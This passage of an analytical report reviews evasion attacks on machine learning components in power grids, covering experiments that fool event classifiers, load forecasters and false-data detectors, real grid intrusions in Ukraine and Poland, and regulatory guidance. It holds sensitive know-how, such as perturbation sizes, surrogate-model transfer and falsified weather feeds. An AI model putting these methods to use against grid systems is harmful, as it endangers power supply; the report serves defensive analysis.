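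The classifiers were four versions of an image-recognition network, and the attacker knew their parameters. Even a fairly small perturbation pushed the classifiers' accuracy below 50%, whereas always answering "line event" would have been right about 72% of the time on the Eastern data. The smallest perturbations that changed a label averaged 1.0 to 2.5% of the signal's size in the East and 2.2 to 3.9% in the West.

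The difference between the grids is consistent with the earlier calculation of how small changes add up. An Eastern recording has about 258,000 values and a Western one about 59,000. In a linear model with equal weights, the Western perturbation would need to be about twice as large as the Eastern one, relative to the signal. For the four classifiers, it was between 1.6 and 2.2 times as large.

Engineered features do not necessarily protect a model from evasion attacks. *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models* (2024) used physics-based features and simpler classifiers on a simulated 500-bus grid, and attacks still reduced accuracy significantly.

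Cheng, Yu and Follum (2025) later added limits on what the false signals could look like, in *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability*. They measured the noise in two years of data from 40 Western units. The signal-to-noise ratio normally had a standard deviation of 1.6 decibels, so they allowed an attack to change it by at most 1 decibel. They also required that a statistical test find no clear difference between the noise before and after the attack.

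In these tests, attacks transferred poorly between models. Perturbations calculated for one network misled another in 34% of cases in one pairing and 20% in another, while the figure for images can exceed 60%. An attacker without access to the real classifier is therefore worse off on this task than in image recognition. *FEVA-ICS* (2026), a robustness benchmark for intrusion detectors in industrial control systems, reports a similar result, with an attack that queried the detector consistently doing better than attacks built on surrogate models.

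The noise limits are an advance over measuring only the size of a perturbation. However, they do not ensure that the altered power, voltage and frequency at 40 places fit the laws of power flow, so comparing locations might still expose the attack. *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence that cleans the signals before they reach the classifier, using a model that learns to remove noise. This leaves the classifier unchanged but adds a step to a task that has to run in real time.

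### What equipment can reveal

Tests on real equipment can show that a device ignores a false message or that a defence responds too late. A simulation can show this only if its designer already knows how the device behaves and includes that behaviour. The Karlsruhe relays rejected or withstood attacks that researchers had treated as dangerous for years, and only a test on real devices could have shown this.

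The evidence is limited, though. None of these experiments tested how a physical relay responds to an input designed to evade a learned model. There are also fewer independent tests than papers, because Mutua and colleagues used the same public data as the Vanderbilt team, the Karlsruhe papers come from one laboratory, and the studies of US disturbances come from one research group. Sánchez and colleagues reviewed 34 papers on attacks against learned models in power grids and found a lack of work on substations, where a wrong decision can disconnect a line within milliseconds.

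## What is known from working grids

An evasion attack can disturb a real grid only if a machine learning model is in service there and an attacker can reach its inputs. Operators publish little about either condition. The best recent evidence comes from one operator's account of its own models and from official investigations of attacks on power equipment.

### Learned components in service

Zhang and colleagues cite three examples of machine learning in real power systems, all from 2023 or earlier. The most detailed recent account by an operator is *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. The table lists the three older examples, ERCOT's models, and the PJM load forecast described earlier.

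| Learned component | Organisation | Latest known status | Role of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees for security assessment | iTesla project, Europe | Toolbox developed | Supports operators' decisions |
| Decision trees for security assessment | Entergy, New Orleans | Validated on the company's grid | Labels conditions as secure or insecure |
| Software to run the network | RTE, France | Research aim | Would act by itself |
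| Load forecast | PJM | In use in 2019 | Goes into the dispatch calculation |
| Forecasts of battery charge and large flexible loads | ERCOT | In use in 2025 | Informs staff |
| Search for errors in dispatch data | ERCOT | In development in 2025 | Would inform staff |

The iTesla, Entergy and RTE examples are weak evidence of daily use, because a toolbox, a validation study and a research aim may never be used in a control room. ERCOT's two forecasting tools are better evidence. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption at short notice. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update every hour. They average the results of seven models, mostly based on decision trees, and an LSTM adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff read the results in an internal web tool that helps them analyse problems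 in the market.

None of the machine learning components in use switches equipment by itself. PJM's load forecast comes closest, because the dispatch software uses it to calculate how much each generator should produce. ERCOT says adoption of machine learning has been slow, partly because the models are hard to interpret. It thinks large language models could one day recommend emergency actions such as load shedding, but an operator would still make the decision.

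Utilities that run local networks may be further along in using machine learning. T&D World (2025) describes AWARE, a Southern California Edison system that looks for small distortions in electrical waveforms, which can be signs of stressed equipment. According to Utility Dive, utilities already use deep learning to forecast load and weather, plan tree trimming, manage demand response and coordinate small generators and batteries. The last two uses are closer to control than forecasting is, because the software may send signals to customers' equipment.

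Some learned components may come inside equipment that operators buy. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries, describes local controllers that run small trained models for tasks such as balancing load. Suppliers also build in models that predict how the grid's frequency will behave. CISA urges operators to make suppliers disclose such features, which suggests that some operators do not know about all the models they run. Even if every operator published a list of its learned components, the lists would therefore probably be incomplete.

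### Inputs from outside the control room

Forecasters depend on data that the operator does not produce. ERCOT's archives include figures from outside vendors and from companies that trade in its market, as well as its own meter readings. Weather data are the clearest example, and the attack on Swiss load forecasts altered only those. An operator can easily compare forecasts from different weather companies, but this helps only if it is done before the forecast goes into the model.

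ERCOT points out that existing data that nobody needed to protect may become critical once a new model uses it for operating decisions. The operator may then have to add security and a backup source, which raises the cost of the model.

Customers' solar panels and batteries are a different problem, because the operator often has no direct readings from them. ERCOT is considering a model that would infer their activity from dips in substation load when prices rise. Owners could mislead such a model by changing when they charge or discharge. Because the readings would be true, this would not be an evasion attack in the sense used here, and no check on the data could catch it.

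Published data help an attacker build a surrogate model. The US Energy Information Administration publishes hourly electricity demand by region, and Europe's association of transmission operators publishes similar figures. ERCOT has also named the types of model it uses for forecasting. The Swiss experiment assumed that the attacker knew the type of model, and ERCOT's disclosure makes that assumption more plausible.

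Access to the model itself is harder to get. Grid security standards limit ERCOT's use of cloud services, and it would need to buy its own computers for heavy machine-learning work. That makes it less likely that an outsider could query one of its models, as many black-box attacks require.

### What real attackers targeted

Zografopoulos and colleagues single out the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 as the most notable real incidents. In December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. In both cases the attackers sent commands to equipment and did not need to mislead a model.

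The best-documented recent case is in Poland. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams. At the farms, they damaged the remote terminal units that send data to the network operator, as well as some protective relays, operators' computers and communication devices.

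The network operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska concludes that the attackers' access also put generation at risk. It estimates that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to erase the data on the company's computers, but security software detected and blocked the malware. At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, an attack shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heating.

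In the attack on the farms, one group reached equipment at 30 separate sites and damaged it on the same day. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so scattering meters across a grid does little on its own to protect it. The attackers destroyed the terminal units, but someone with that much access might instead have been able to falsify what the units reported.

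Falsified readings from one wind farm would still have to agree with readings from elsewhere. A wind farm is often a bus at the end of a single line. A consistent attack on such a bus would need four meters, two at the farm and two in the network company's substation at the other end of the line. An attacker with access to many farms would therefore still lack some of the necessary meters, unless the network has none at the substation end.

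Reports from 2026 describe further attacks in less detail. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports a four-day shutdown. The wider British supply was unaffected, and in late August the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. In December, pro-Russian hackers replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor, a page residents use to follow power cuts (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*). A few days later, *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* (Geller, 2026) described a new campaign against the US energy sector. The security company Palo Alto Networks attributes it to CyberAv3ngers, a group that experts link to earlier attacks on US water utilities.

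None of these accounts describes an evasion attack on a learned component, but such attacks do appear in laboratory work. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) refers to several studies in which the university's researchers tricked AI systems with false or manipulated data.

### Why the lack of reports proves little

A successful evasion attack may look like an ordinary mistake. Forecasts are sometimes wrong without interference, and an operator who sees a bad one would first suspect the weather or the model. If the attacker restores the true data afterwards and nobody has kept a copy of what the model received, no evidence of the attack may remain.

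ERCOT staff check the results of the real-time market and have traced most price anomalies to errors in the dispatch program's input data. The current check follows fixed rules and takes a lot of time. ERCOT says some errors could remain undetected for more than six months, even though nobody is trying to hide them. The dispatch program is not a learned component, but the same kind of error in a learned forecaster's input would probably be no easier to find.

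Attackers also destroy evidence, and disclosure is slow. In Poland, they reset the firewalls at the farms, and investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them. The public learned about the attack on the smaller heat and power plant more than seven months after it happened, and the investigation took over three months. Disclosure was this slow even though the attack stopped a turbine, which is far more conspicuous than a wrong label from a model.

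The effect of silence on a reasonable estimate depends on how likely a report would be. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that at least one evasion attack on a grid has taken place. If such an attack had only a 10% chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower the estimate to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 18\%.$$

If the chance of a report were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 2%. Both starting figures are invented, but the low chance of a report seems more realistic for an attack that leaves equipment intact.

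There may also be few reported attacks because attackers have had little to gain from misleading learned components, if few are in service and most only advise people. The record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if operators gave models more control.

### The objection that simpler attacks exist

An attacker who can already alter data in a control room can probably do harm more directly, by opening breakers, as in Ukraine, or erasing software, as in Poland. An evasion attack requires much more knowledge and preparation, and it achieves nothing unless the operator acts on the wrong output.

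The Polish case strongly supports this objection. Intruders had been exploring the large plant's network since March 2025 and were particularly interested in its industrial control systems, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they carried out the December attack. The December attackers had time to prepare something subtle, but they tried to wipe the computers instead.

An attacker with no access to a control room may have a simpler option than an evasion attack. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the European grid could lose synchronisation if malware changed the power consumption of more than 2.5 million infected devices. That is a very large number, but the attacker would not need to know anything about a model.

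An attacker can mislead a load forecaster without breaking into the operator's network by falsifying the weather forecast it uses. However, any forecasting method that uses temperature would respond to a false one, so only the additional error is due to the learned model. The operator can also correct a bad day-ahead plan as the day goes on.

Another reply is that hiding is useful in itself. Staff notice a destroyed device at once and start to repair it, but undetected false data can mislead operators for as long as the attacker wants. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, hid the sabotage by playing recorded normal readings back to the plant's monitoring system, even though its makers had full control of the equipment. Being noticed can also end an attack before it does any damage, as with the malware blocked at the Polish plant.

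Evasion of learned detectors of false meter readings is mostly a future concern. Neither PJM nor ERCOT describes such a detector in use. ERCOT mentions software that would recognise unusual readings from a source, but only as a possible application. If an operator has not installed a learned detector, an attacker has no need to evade one, and consistent false data already pass the residual test.

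The objection assumes an intruder who wants to cause damage, so it is weakest against someone who wants money. Companies that trade in ERCOT's market submit data as part of their normal business, so a dishonest trader would not need to break in. The trader would want the grid to keep running and would profit only while the error stayed hidden, so opening a breaker would be useless. The error-finding tool that ERCOT is developing would be an obvious target. This kind of attack is hypothetical, since nothing in ERCOT's account suggests that any past error was deliberate.

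On present evidence, the objection is convincing for sabotage by an intruder who is already inside, but much less convincing for fraud or for an attacker who can reach only outside data. It is about how likely an evasion attack is, not how much harm one could do. If operators later let learned controllers act within seconds, misleading a controller might become one of the simpler attacks.

### The falling cost of getting in

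Reporting from 2026 suggests that access to power equipment is becoming easier. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that AI has reduced the time and expertise hackers need, though it has not fundamentally changed how they break in. Attackers once had to obtain specialised devices or study the manuals. In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in critical infrastructure.

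*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test by the security company Frenos of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three models produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts, while the strongest US open-weight model did so in 5.2%. The researchers gave the models information about the targets and did not have them break into anything, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would do against a defended network.

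Easier access weakens one defence against evasion attacks, which is that few people can reach a grid's data. But it makes crude attacks, such as opening a breaker, easier by just as much, and misleading a model still takes more work than that.

### What officials ask of operators

CISA's guidance deals with manipulated model inputs most directly. It is voluntary and covers all kinds of industrial equipment. CISA asks operators to watch for signs of manipulation and to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, the descriptions of possible attacks that guide their defences. It also asks them to list every AI component, record its inputs and outputs, and test it away from live equipment before deploying it.

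A modest measure would be to store the inputs a forecaster receives, so that an operator could later compare each temperature with the measured one and tell a false feed from a bad model. Without this record, most evasion attacks would be impossible to prove.

CISA also advises operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person involved. This protects against some errors, but a person who sees the same false readings as the model may approve the same wrong action. In that case, it is more useful for staff to check the model's output against other sensors, as CISA also suggests, provided the attacker has not compromised those sensors too.

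Another recommendation is to set thresholds at which a system returns to ordinary automation or manual control, for example when a model performs poorly. This works for a load forecaster, whose errors become visible within hours, but works badly for a learned detector, because an attack it misses does not show up as an error. Saman Zonouz, who leads Georgia Tech's research on the subject, similarly argues that the grid as a whole should keep operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it.

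CISA tells operators to compare a model's false alarms with how often real events occur. Attacks on a grid are rare, so false alarms would far outnumber them. A detector that checks SCADA readings every four seconds makes 21,600 decisions a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 22 false alarms a day, perhaps for years before a real attack, and staff would probably learn to ignore it.

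The guidance does not specify how robust a model should be or how to measure robustness. CISA acknowledges that current international technical standards for AI mostly cover office computing rather than industrial equipment. An operator could follow every recommendation and still not know whether a change of half a degree in a weather forecast would make its load forecasts unreliable.

Binding rules in North America protect data and equipment rather than models. In March 2026 the federal energy regulator, FERC, approved a new version of one of NERC's mandatory standards for critical infrastructure, which strengthens security for lower-impact systems (FERC, 2026). The attack on the Polish farms shows why small sites matter, since one group can reach many of them together. Another standard covers real-time data exchanged between control centres, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC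 CIP Updates for 2026*. A weather company's forecast does not come from a control centre, so that standard appears not to cover it, although it is the input that is easiest to reach from outside.

After the Polish attack, the US Department of Energy and CISA gave operators more basic advice, telling them to change default passwords immediately and require their suppliers to do the same (*Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*). This is sensible if simple attacks are more likely, and better passwords would also keep out some people who might falsify readings. The department also commissioned a white paper from Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, on the uses, benefits and possible consequences of AI in transmission and distribution. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York had audited its utilities'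 use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency".

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. It requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against evasion, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

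The act defines a safety component narrowly, as a system that directly protects equipment or people, and its introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A controller that sheds load in an emergency would probably qualify, but an ordinary load forecaster or a learned detector used only to recognise false data probably would not.

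## What the surveys of the research show

There is almost no direct evidence about evasion attacks from working grids, so any judgement of the risk depends on published experiments. Surveys of these experiments list many successful attacks, but the number partly reflects what is easy to study and publish.

### How the literature grew

Research on attacks against grid models began in 2018 with the tests on voltage signals and a building's electricity use. By 2023, Zhang and colleagues had compiled a table of 31 entries from 32 papers. They compared their review with 15 surveys of attacks on machine learning, which covered fields such as speech recognition and self-driving cars but not the grid. They knew of one earlier review of power systems, which was brief and included very few papers.

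General surveys of grid security began to cover the subject later. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues, 2024) compared itself with five surveys from 2020 to 2023, none of which discussed attacks on machine learning. By August 2026, the task force report by Zografopoulos and colleagues had a chapter on these attacks.

A fourth survey, *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023), covers all kinds of cyber-physical systems, in which software monitors or controls physical equipment. Wang's team searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar and examined the first five pages of results for each combination of search terms. They concentrated on work from 2018 to March 2023, excluded white-box attacks, which they considered unrealistic, and considered a method's novelty when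 choosing papers. The introductions by Zhang's and Zibaeirad's teams give no search terms, dates or rules for excluding papers. Engineers from universities, US national laboratories and a company jointly wrote the task force report.

| Survey | Subject | Coverage of attacks on machine learning | Most common target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Attacks on machine learning in power grids | 32 papers in the main table | Forecasters (7 of 31 entries) and detectors of false data (6) |
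| Wang and colleagues | Evasion in all cyber-physical systems | About 36 attack studies, of which about eight use electricity data | Detectors of network intrusion (more than half) |
| Zibaeirad and colleagues | All of smart-grid security | A short passage in a survey with 386 references | None in particular |
| Zografopoulos and colleagues | Security and resilience of digital grids | About two of 45 pages | Detectors of false data |

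Controllers trained by reinforcement learning come third in the 2023 review, with five entries. These counts measure how much interest researchers take in each target, not how exposed grid operators are. Forecasting models are already in use, but learned detectors of false meter readings may not be. At least three of the 32 papers also deal with poisoning rather than evasion.

The growing number of papers is weak evidence of a growing danger. A researcher can apply a published attack method to a new grid model without new equipment, and many teams use the same methods, test systems and public data. Some surveys also cover their authors' own work. This is natural in a small field, but a survey that repeats its authors' earlier result does not confirm it. Mingyang Sun is an author of the 2023 review and of the work on two attacks it describes, one on an emergency controller and one on a power-flow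 solver. Subhash Lakshminarayana is an author of both the task force report and the study of moving-target defence.

### Three stages that overlap

Zhang and colleagues divide the research into three stages. First, researchers showed that general attack methods could fool models trained on grid data. Then they added constraints from the grid, such as the laws of physics and the residual test. Finally, they designed attacks to affect grid operation, for example by raising generation costs or causing voltage problems.

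The stages are a useful way to sort studies, but they overlap in time. In 2019, Chen, Tan and Zhang traced the effects of false temperature data through to load shedding. In 2025, Mutua and colleagues altered recorded grid data without describing any check that the result was physically consistent. A study can also reach the third stage without the second. The 2019 study did so because weather data do not go through state estimation.

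Few studies in the review reached the third stage. Only four of the 31 entries list a consequence for the grid or its costs: a financial loss, steeper swings in demand, an overloaded line and a network that might split into separate parts. The others list a change in a model's accuracy, error or score. The table slightly understates the research, because its entry for the 2019 study gives the forecast error but leaves out the load shedding.

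The choice of measure affects which attack looks worst. For models that detect electricity theft, according to the review, the stolen profit matters more than the difference between the true and false readings. A thief who slightly lowers every reading for a year may gain more than one who completely falsifies the readings for a single day.

### Where the surveys disagree

The surveys differ most on how much access an attacker would have. Zibaeirad and colleagues call evasion a practical and immediate threat because an attacker only needs to query the model. Wang and colleagues consider it difficult to query models freely in cyber-physical systems and note that models in critical infrastructure may not accept outside queries. The limits on ERCOT's use of cloud services support Wang and colleagues' view, at least for models that an operator runs itself.

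The 2024 survey also states that these attacks can severely disrupt a smart grid and possibly cut off power. It cites five general machine-learning papers, but they don't support the claim because none of them tests a power grid. Simulations of load forecasting and control do give the claim some support.

The term "black-box" can mislead, because Wang and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not know the model but may have some or all of its training data. They exclude white-box attacks because an attacker would rarely know everything about a model, which is reasonable for a survey of likely attacks. Zhang and colleagues include white-box attacks as a worst case, which is also reasonable because their survey covers possible damage.

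Estimates of how well attacks transfer from a surrogate to the real model also vary. Wang and colleagues found success rates of about 73% to 100% in the surveyed studies that reported one. Attacks transferred much less successfully on recorded US disturbances and when perturbations were tailored to individual power-quality signals. The US results appeared after the survey. Most attacks in the survey were on network traffic, so its high rates may not apply to electrical signals.

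Two of the surveys seem to contradict each other about the same experiment, which attacked a model that predicts the critical clearing time, or how long a fault can last before generators fall out of step. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack lengthened the predicted time by nearly 50 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues report that it made the prediction much too short and so concealed a serious failure. But too short a prediction would make the grid look less stable than it is, so only the first account describes a hidden danger. Particular results cited in a survey are therefore worth checking in the original paper.

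### What the experiments included

The next table compares 18 of the attack experiments described in earlier sections. A dash means the altered data, such as weather forecasts or the currents a relay measures, would not normally go through the residual test.

| Study and target | Attacker's knowledge of the model | Test system or data | Residual test | Physical effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
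| Chen, Tan and Deka, 2018: voltage signals, building demand | Surrogate trained on the same data | Simulated signals, one simulated building | – | No |
| Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019: load forecast | Surrogate or queries | Swiss demand, seven simulated generators | – | Load shedding, cost |
| Tian and colleagues, 2022: power quality | Full, or surrogate | Simulated signals | – | No |
| Heinrich and colleagues, 2023: wind forecast | Full | Real wind data | – | No |
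| Ardito and colleagues, 2024: fault prediction | Full | 13 nodes | – | No |
| Efatinasab and colleagues, 2024: stability | Full, or outputs only | 4 nodes | – | No |
| Afrin and Ardakanian, 2023: state estimation | Surrogate, or full | 33 buses | Yes, but lenient | No |
| Parker, 2026: power flow | Full | 14 buses | No, but inputs obeyed power flow | No |
| Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021: control | Queries | 6 and 39 buses | No | Overloaded line |
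| Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022: emergency control | Full, or a similar controller | 39 buses | No | Voltage recovery |
| Chung and Zhang, 2026: voltage control | Full | One distribution network | No | Voltage violations |
| Li and colleagues, 2020: false data detector | Surrogate | 39 buses | Yes | No |
| Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025: false data detector | Full, or out of date | 14 to 118 buses | Yes | No |
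| Ren and colleagues, 2026: detector of line attacks | Surrogate trained on intercepted outputs | 30 and 118 buses | Not reported | No |
| Ozdagli and colleagues, 2020: disturbances | Full | Recordings from a scaled-down grid | No | No |
| Mutua and colleagues, 2025: intrusions | Surrogate trained on separate data | The same recordings | No | No |
| Khaw and colleagues, 2024: relay protection | Full | Three simulated substations | – | Inferred: relay would trip |
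| Cheng and colleagues, 2025: disturbances | Surrogate | Recordings from the US grid | No | No |

None of these studies both included the residual test and measured a physical effect. The test could have applied in 11 of them, but only three included it. Four measured a physical effect, all in simulation. Zeng, Sun and colleagues' attack on a learned power-flow solver came closer to combining the two, but Zhang and colleagues report only a fall in the solver's performance, not an overloaded line or a loss of supply.

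Researchers have tested the steps of a successful attack mostly in separate experiments. Some experiments have shown that false readings can pass the checks and mislead a model, and others that wrong outputs can harm a simulated grid. They don't establish that the false readings that pass the checks would cause that harm. The lack of combined tests matters less for attacks that use weather forecasts.

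### Small grids and simulated data

The largest test system in the table has 118 buses, while a real transmission grid can have thousands. A larger grid could be easier to attack, because the model has more inputs, or harder, because the attacker may have to reach more meters.

Wang and colleagues describe an attack by Niazazari and colleagues on a classifier of grid events in a nine-bus system, which shows how hard it is to extrapolate from a small test system to a large grid. When the attacker controlled one location, about 2% of the false inputs built on a surrogate model also fooled the real classifier. With three locations, 90% did. On a grid of 3,000 buses, an attacker might still need only three locations, or might need a third of the buses, which would be 1,000.

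In another experiment in the same survey, Song and colleagues found that an attacker had to falsify the voltage at about half the buses of a 39-bus system to evade a neural network. That would be difficult on a grid with scattered substations.

Data that researchers describe as real may come partly from a simulation. The 2023 review lists among its real-world datasets demand figures from New York's grid operator, which researchers combined with a standard test system to produce meter readings. It also lists half-hourly consumption from 3,000 Irish smart meters, which researchers altered to create examples of electricity theft. The demand in such data is real, but the network's faults, missing readings and changes of layout may not be.

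A major advantage of simulated data is that the researcher knows the true state of the grid and can calculate the correct answer for any altered input. A researcher using recorded data can't rerun the day to see what would have happened. Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend more tests on physical testbeds or working systems, because an attack that succeeds on a dataset may fail on equipment.

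The surveys also criticise the lack of a common set of attacked data. Each team generates its own false inputs, usually for its own model, which makes detection rates hard to compare. A shared dataset would help, but a defence could do well on it and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

### Surrogates trained on the victim's data

According to Wang and colleagues, transferred attacks have proved effective when the attacker trains the surrogate on all or nearly all of the real model's training data. They think an attacker could collect that much data by eavesdropping for a long time, but that would itself be a serious security breach. In the 39-bus experiment by Song and colleagues, the surrogate also had the same settings as the real model, which the survey calls too ideal for the real world.

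Some attackers needed less information. Niazazari and colleagues found that 60% of false inputs transferred to the target model when the attacker knew only 25 events, compared with over 80% with 150. Mutua and colleagues trained the surrogates on separate data and the attack still worked, although all the data came from the same small test grid. A harder test would be to train the surrogate on one utility's data and attack a model trained by another.

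### Missing comparisons

Five of the studies in the table compared their attack with random changes: those by Heinrich, Ardito, Efatinasab, Ren, and Chen and Arnold, each with colleagues. This comparison can show whether a model has a weakness that only a deliberate attacker is likely to exploit, as the wind forecasters did, or is unreliable in general, as one of the stability classifiers was.

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no research had yet explored how human perception affects evasion attacks. A false reading might fool a model but appear to an operator as a series of odd peaks on a control-room screen. Most studies limit the size of the perturbation instead of measuring whether operators would notice it, but a small, jagged change may be easier to see than a larger, smooth one. Researchers could show trained operators true and false readings and record how often they notice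 the difference.

### Successful attacks are easier to publish

A paper that breaks a model has an obvious result, while one that fails to break it may only show that the attack was weak. Suppose that 100 teams each attack a different model and 40 succeed. If 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures appear in print, the share of published attacks that succeed is

$$\frac{40 \times 0.9}{40 \times 0.9 + 60 \times 0.2} = \frac{36}{48} = 75\%.$$

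These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for power grids. But every entry in the 2023 review lists some harm to the model or the grid, though the harm was small in a few cases.

Surveys can add to the bias. When a study tested several sizes of perturbation, Wang and colleagues chose one that made the attack highly effective for their summary tables. This is a sensible way to show what an attack can do, but it overstates the attack's typical effect. Selecting papers partly for novelty may also leave out repeat tests of old methods, which would show whether the first results were reliable.

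The bias is not complete, because some published tests show security classifiers, a wind forecaster and real relays withstanding attacks. Papers that propose defences probably have the opposite bias, since a defence that fails is hard to publish. Selective publication therefore distorts estimates of how often attacks succeed and how well defences work, but a valid demonstration that a particular model can fail still holds.

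### Do the experiments address a real security problem?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defending image classifiers mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. In the usual game, the attacker receives an image and may change it only slightly. A real attacker could often choose a completely different image and would have no reason to keep the change small.

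Part of this criticism applies to grids. A limit of 5% on each reading is often arbitrary, because consistent false data can be much larger and still pass the residual test. But a grid also has real constraints, such as equipment limits, error checks and the time between readings. An experiment that includes them can represent an actual security problem better than most experiments on photographs. Many of the studies in the table left out at least one constraint that would have applied.

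Training on unrealistic attacks might still make a model more robust. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained models for text classification, botnet detection and malware detection on altered inputs that could not occur in practice, then attacked the models with realistic ones. Depending on the task, the unrealistic examples either protected the model as well as realistic ones did or helped only a little.

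None of the three tasks involved a grid, so a grid developer cannot assume either outcome. Standard attacks mostly produce readings that conflict with one another, and a model may learn to resist those but not false readings that are consistent. A developer who uses adversarial training should therefore test the trained model against attacks that obey the power flow equations.

Researchers can reply to all these criticisms that such tests are meant to find weaknesses before anyone relies on a model. This is a good reply to the complaint that no such attack on a working grid is known. A simulation takes few resources, and a developer who discovers that falsifying a temperature by half a degree ruins a forecast can fix the model before it affects customers. The attacker's unrealistic knowledge also matters less, because the aim is to test the worst case.

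The reply is less convincing when no operator would install the model. Several of the attacked classifiers performed poorly on clean data, so little can be learned from their failures about a well-built product. An operator also can't judge from a demonstrated weakness how much to spend on fixing it, especially when an intruder may have simpler ways to do harm. An operator would learn more from testing its own forecaster with the usual weather data and reserves, even if the test used an attack method from 2018.
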